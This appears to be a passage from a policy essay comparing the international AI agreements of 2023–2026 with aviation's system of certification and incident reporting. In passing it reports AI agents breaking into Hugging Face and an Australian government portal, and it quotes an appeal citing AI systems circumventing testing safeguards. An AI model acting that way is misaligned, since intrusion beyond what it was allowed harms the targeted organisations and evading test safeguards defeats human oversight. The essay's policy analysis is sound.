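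Companies made their own promises at Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 that signed first, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. In aviation, this would be like a manufacturer writing its own certification basis and issuing its own certificate. The companies also promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, but did not specifically promise to report their own incidents.

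Later agreements had even less in common with aviation. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly set out how both would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The panel's 40 members can assess evidence, and the dialogue lets every country discuss it. Neither can set binding standards for developers or check whether governments enforce them.

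At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries called for "open," "inclusive," and "ethical" AI (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). They focused on access to the technology, the market power of large companies and AI's effect on the environment. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The table shows which of aviation's elements each text contains, with the relevant words.

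| Text | Certification of states | Approval before release | Incident reporting | Protection for reporters | Mention of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | No | No, only testing "before deployment" | "reporting of incidents among organizations" | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | No, only "systems for safety testing" | No | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (2024) | No | No | "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | No | No |
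| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | No | No, only "credible external evaluations" | No | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | No | No, companies apply their own "thresholds" | Only outsiders' "reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | No | No |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | No | No | No | No |

The few provisions on incidents are weaker without protection for the people who report them. Like pilots before NASA took over collecting their reports, AI engineers have reason to keep quiet about mistakes that could be used against them. By September 2026, more than 100 AI experts and evaluators had signed an open letter asking frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators and protect them from retaliation, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says*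 (2026). Because this protection is for outsiders who find problems, it would not help an employee who had caused one.

### What governments proposed in 2026

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced the most widely supported text and one of the least demanding. At first 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The United States and China both endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The preamble is about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes, which also include economic growth and science, according to Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted,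 Resilient & Efficient AI*. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), so it does not require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by the time leaders met at the UN General Assembly in September. Almost two-thirds of the leaders mentioned AI in their speeches, according to an internal UN report cited by Regroup Playbook. Several governments now wanted specific rules.

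| Government | Position in September 2026 | Closest part of aviation's system |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A framework convention, mandatory testing and incident reporting | A treaty with technical annexes, testing before approval, mandatory reporting |
| Germany | Mandatory testing and incident reporting | Testing before approval, mandatory reporting |
| Finland and Norway | Mandatory testing, joint reporting of serious incidents, perhaps a new institution | Testing before approval, notice to other states, common standards |
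| Türkiye | A UN convention | A treaty |
| United Kingdom | Global principles | None |
| United States and China | A channel for AI incidents | Notice to another state |

Of these governments, Singapore's had made the most direct comparison with aviation. According to The Straits Times, Josephine Teo said in a LinkedIn post on 17 September that AI may eventually need a regime like civil aviation's, and that the subject needed more research and testing. In the meantime, she wanted Singapore to build safeguards as it adopted AI.

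A framework convention usually sets general aims and a procedure for agreeing on detailed rules later. The Chicago Convention works similarly, because ICAO's Council can change the technical annexes without every parliament having to ratify a new treaty. This would suit AI, since a test written into a treaty could be out of date before the treaty took effect. But countries can sign a framework convention and then fail to agree on the detailed rules.

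Germany's position would apply internationally what EU law already requires of developers that sell the most capable models in Europe. Türkiye's proposal for a convention is closer to aviation in legal form, although a convention could contain almost anything. The British proposal would require the least of governments, which can usually endorse principles without changing any law.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the Finnish president's office. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (*20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*). The president of the European Commission also signed.

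The appeal combines two of the three practices that AI proposals borrow from aviation. Developers would have to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and report serious incidents jointly. UN members would also work towards an institution that could set standards and "facilitate verification", according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Verification might mean testing developers' models or auditing governments' oversight, as ICAO does.

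Mandatory testing would still fall short of type certification, because a developer could get alarming results and release the model anyway unless somebody had the power to stop it. Joint reporting would be a bigger change. Australia's prime minister learned that OpenAI's agents had breached a government portal only when the company emailed a general inbox. Under a working joint reporting system, an American official who knew about the breach would have had to tell an Australian counterpart.

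### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump met President Xi in Washington later that week. On 25 September the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

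The channel resembles one small part of Annex 13, the duty to notify other states after a crash. It could be valuable in an emergency. If agents from an American test began attacking Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that the American government had not ordered the attacks. But a channel between two governments would not have warned Australia about its portal, and developers elsewhere would learn nothing from an incident unless one of the two governments published what it knew.

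The proposals advanced slowly over the next two months. In October a former OECD chief of staff wrote in IPS Journal that the United States and China were reportedly working on an emergency mechanism, probably the same channel. The article called for any new international body to have one too, along with mandatory registers of AI risks. By November more than 30 countries backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but Regroup Playbook described the wider debate as still "in flux" and predicted that the next UN secretary-general would face pressure to reconcile the competing proposals.

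### Why the declarations contain so little

One possible reason is that no AI disaster had frightened every government. NASA's reporting system followed a crash that killed 92 people, and ICAO's audits followed a rise in accidents. If this explanation is right, governments would have asked for more once AI agents started breaking into real organisations, and many did. In February, 86 countries endorsed a text with no concrete commitments, but in September leaders from 20 countries called for mandatory testing and joint incident reports. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities".

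The incidents were not the only cause, although the timing fits. Støre told a Norwegian newspaper that the initiative responded to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews. Australia is also a doubtful example. By 22 September its government had released a consultation paper proposing to legally require companies to report rogue AI incidents, according to Human Resources Director. But OpenAI had told officials about the breach of the government's portal only on 10 September, and they would normally need more than 12 days to prepare such a paper. The Hugging Face breach could have influenced them, but they probably learned of the portal breach too late.

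Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention not in response to a disaster but because they expected international air travel to grow after the Second World War, and airlines could not fly abroad without permission and common technical rules. An AI developer, by contrast, can offer a model in most countries on the day it is finished. If this difference explains the lack of common rules for AI, we would expect governments to lose little by staying out of an agreement, and companies to ask for common standards mainly where differing national laws cost them money.

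The events of 2026 fit both predictions. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal did not close any foreign market to American or Chinese developers, so the American and Chinese governments had no commercial reason to sign it. Businesses did complain about inconsistent laws. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report warning that differing national AI standards were already raising costs. The predictions will face a stricter test if the European Commission uses its power to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. Developers might then want governments to recognise one another's tests, as aviation regulators do when they validate a foreign design.

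The United States and China may also have kept stronger language out. If so, texts that both endorsed should contain less about incidents than texts that one or both did not endorse.

| Text | United States | China | Provision on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Yes | No | Reporting among developers |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul Declaration and annex (2024) | Yes | No | Possible joint monitoring |
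| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | No concrete commitment |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal (2026) | No | No | Joint reporting of serious incidents |

China endorsed four of the texts but did not sign any of the three that contain a provision on incidents. The United States has been less consistent. It accepted incident reporting in the G7 code in 2023 and joint monitoring at Seoul in 2024, then refused to sign the much weaker Paris statement after Trump returned to office.

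The table is weak evidence that China blocked anything. China mostly joined the larger agreements, and a text that has to satisfy 58 or 193 countries will usually be vague whoever takes part. China also later accepted an incident channel with the United States. It may object less to sharing information than to having other governments supervise its companies through an international body.

American officials have made a similar objection openly. Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he thought China could overtake the United States, according to The Straits Times. At a Security Council meeting in September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," IPS Journal reported. His argument is reasonable against setting detailed requirements for frontier models too early, but it is much weaker against incident reporting, which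 aviation authorities use largely to find out what they do not understand.

The popularity of the nuclear comparison may also have drawn attention away from aviation, leading those who wanted an international body to mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more readily than ICAO, as Støre and Stubb both did. SBS reported that Stubb told Politico he personally preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN system but wanted to leave other options open. Their appeal nevertheless consists mostly of testing, common standards and incident reports, which aviation authorities use every day. Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor at the University of Queensland, has recommended learning from both agencies, and pointed out that ICAO also audits compliance and analyses incidents.

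The nuclear label could still affect what governments negotiate. An official who starts from the IAEA is likely to think first about inspecting developers. One who starts from ICAO may think first about the national regulators that would have to supervise those developers, and would notice sooner that most countries have no such regulator.

Finally, the texts may contain little from aviation because they are short. Diplomats write summit declarations to show what everyone can accept, and leave out procedures that would take months to negotiate. If length explained the gaps, longer texts should contain more of aviation's elements. The G7 code, which is eight pages long in the Japanese ministry's version, has the fullest provision on incidents. But the Seoul ministers' statement has no provision on reporting incidents, though its 19 numbered paragraphs cover subjects from energy use to cultural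 diversity.

The omission of a topic from these texts is therefore weak evidence that governments oppose it. The Paris statement left out incident reporting, but by August 2025, six months later, the EU was requiring some developers to report serious incidents. The absence of state certification is stronger evidence because the long texts omit it as well as the short ones, and none of the governments in the table of proposals clearly asked for it in 2026. Governments could get a bad result from certification, which gives them a reason to prefer duties that fall on companies.

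### What middle powers could gain

Countries that develop few frontier models have more reason than the United States or China to want an organisation like ICAO for AI. Fortune reported that many people had hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, so that its benefits did not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

Under a voting procedure like ICAO's, Singapore and Kenya could help decide how an American developer must test its models, even though neither country has a comparable developer. A superpower could still opt out of a standard, but it would have to do so openly.

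That procedure also gives the United States and China a reason to stay away. Aviation rules apply to every country's airlines, so governments that vote for a costly standard impose it on their own companies. Most governments voting for rules on frontier models would be imposing the costs on other countries' companies. American and Chinese officials would have some reason to expect those governments to approve such rules readily.

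Middle powers could also test models for other countries. In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a toolkit for checking whether AI systems are fair, robust and explainable. It designated a national AI safety institute in 2024 and has brought researchers from different countries together every year since 2025. Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, told The Straits Times that his country had credibility with both the United States and China and could become the place "where the world goes to get AI checked". Yap has a stake in the idea, but it addresses a real problem. A Chinese regulator has little reason to trust an American laboratory's test of an American model, and vice versa.

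A neutral tester would have difficulty getting the models. Singapore's aviation authority can bar an airline from flying there until it has seen the airline's papers, and Singapore's airport is important enough for most airlines to comply. A frontier developer could do without Singaporean customers much more easily. It might also worry that a foreign tester would leak its secrets, and its own government might forbid it to share them. The tester would therefore need either the developers' consent or an agreement by larger markets to require its tests.

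Yap also suggested making the largest developers pay most of the cost of testing. He compared this with aviation, where a small radio-controlled plane need not meet the same rules as an Airbus A380. This would appeal to a small country, because its own start-ups would face lighter duties than the foreign companies it most wants to control. The FRONTIER Act uses similar tiers, though it sorts developers partly by revenue and spending.

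A country can also have influence without a formal vote. Karanasios argued that Australia could help build an international consensus even though it has little power over the large technology companies. He pointed to its restrictions on young people's use of social media, which affected debate in other countries. An Australian law on reporting rogue AI incidents could also affect debate abroad, especially if other governments copied its definitions.

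### Whether an agreement could work without the United States and China

Alan Tan, a Singaporean aviation lawyer, told The Straits Times that any attempt to establish AI safeguards and a global consensus is "bound to fail" unless Washington and Beijing take part. The two countries supply most of the technology and disagree on how much to prioritise safety. Tan said nobody disputes that aircraft need rigorous safety rules, but governments still disagree about the basic aim for AI. China responded to Amodei's call to slow down with warnings about "fearmongering" and "vicious competition".

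Tan's precedent for letting the two powers lead was the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons bilaterally, while a separate non-proliferation treaty included many more states. A week after Teo's remark, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue that could be a first step toward a wider agreement. It could also take the place of one if the two governments find that a private channel meets their needs.

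Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, was more optimistic. He thought countries could agree on global AI rules before the end of this decade because, unlike the pioneers of aviation, they already know that they want independent and internationally trusted safety checks. Knowing the aim saves some time, but governments still had to decide who would do the checks and what a model must do to pass, and they had made little visible progress on either question by November.

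Aviation's history only partly supports Tan's argument. ICAO worked without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join until 1970. But the United States, which made most of the world's transport aircraft, was a member from the beginning. An AI agreement without either power would be more like an ICAO without the main aircraft-making countries.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. The 30 or so countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could share incident reports without anyone else's permission. They could require companies that sell AI services in their markets to report serious incidents there, and warn each other about what they learned. They would miss many failures inside American and Chinese laboratories, including near misses in testing that never affected a customer, but they would know more than they do now.

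Governments could also require tests before release in their own markets. The European Union is probably large enough that most developers would comply, and Canada, Australia and Singapore might get better terms by joining it than by acting alone. Certifying how states supervise AI developers would be the hardest practice to establish. An audit of Finland or Kenya would be of limited use if nobody could audit the two countries where most frontier developers work.

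Even if both superpowers joined, they might use their influence to block criticism. The essay in IPS Journal describes a rule that could help. Members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention approve assessments of one another's laws by "consensus minus one", so a single country cannot veto a report. An AI organisation with the same rule could publish a critical audit of the United States over American objections, unless another member also objected.

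A more immediate problem in the same essay is who would attend the meetings. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, works because each country sends officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and according to the essay those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. ICAO could leave enforcement to national authorities because many countries already had them. Most of the governments now calling for an international AI body would first have to decide which of their officials could carry out its rules.
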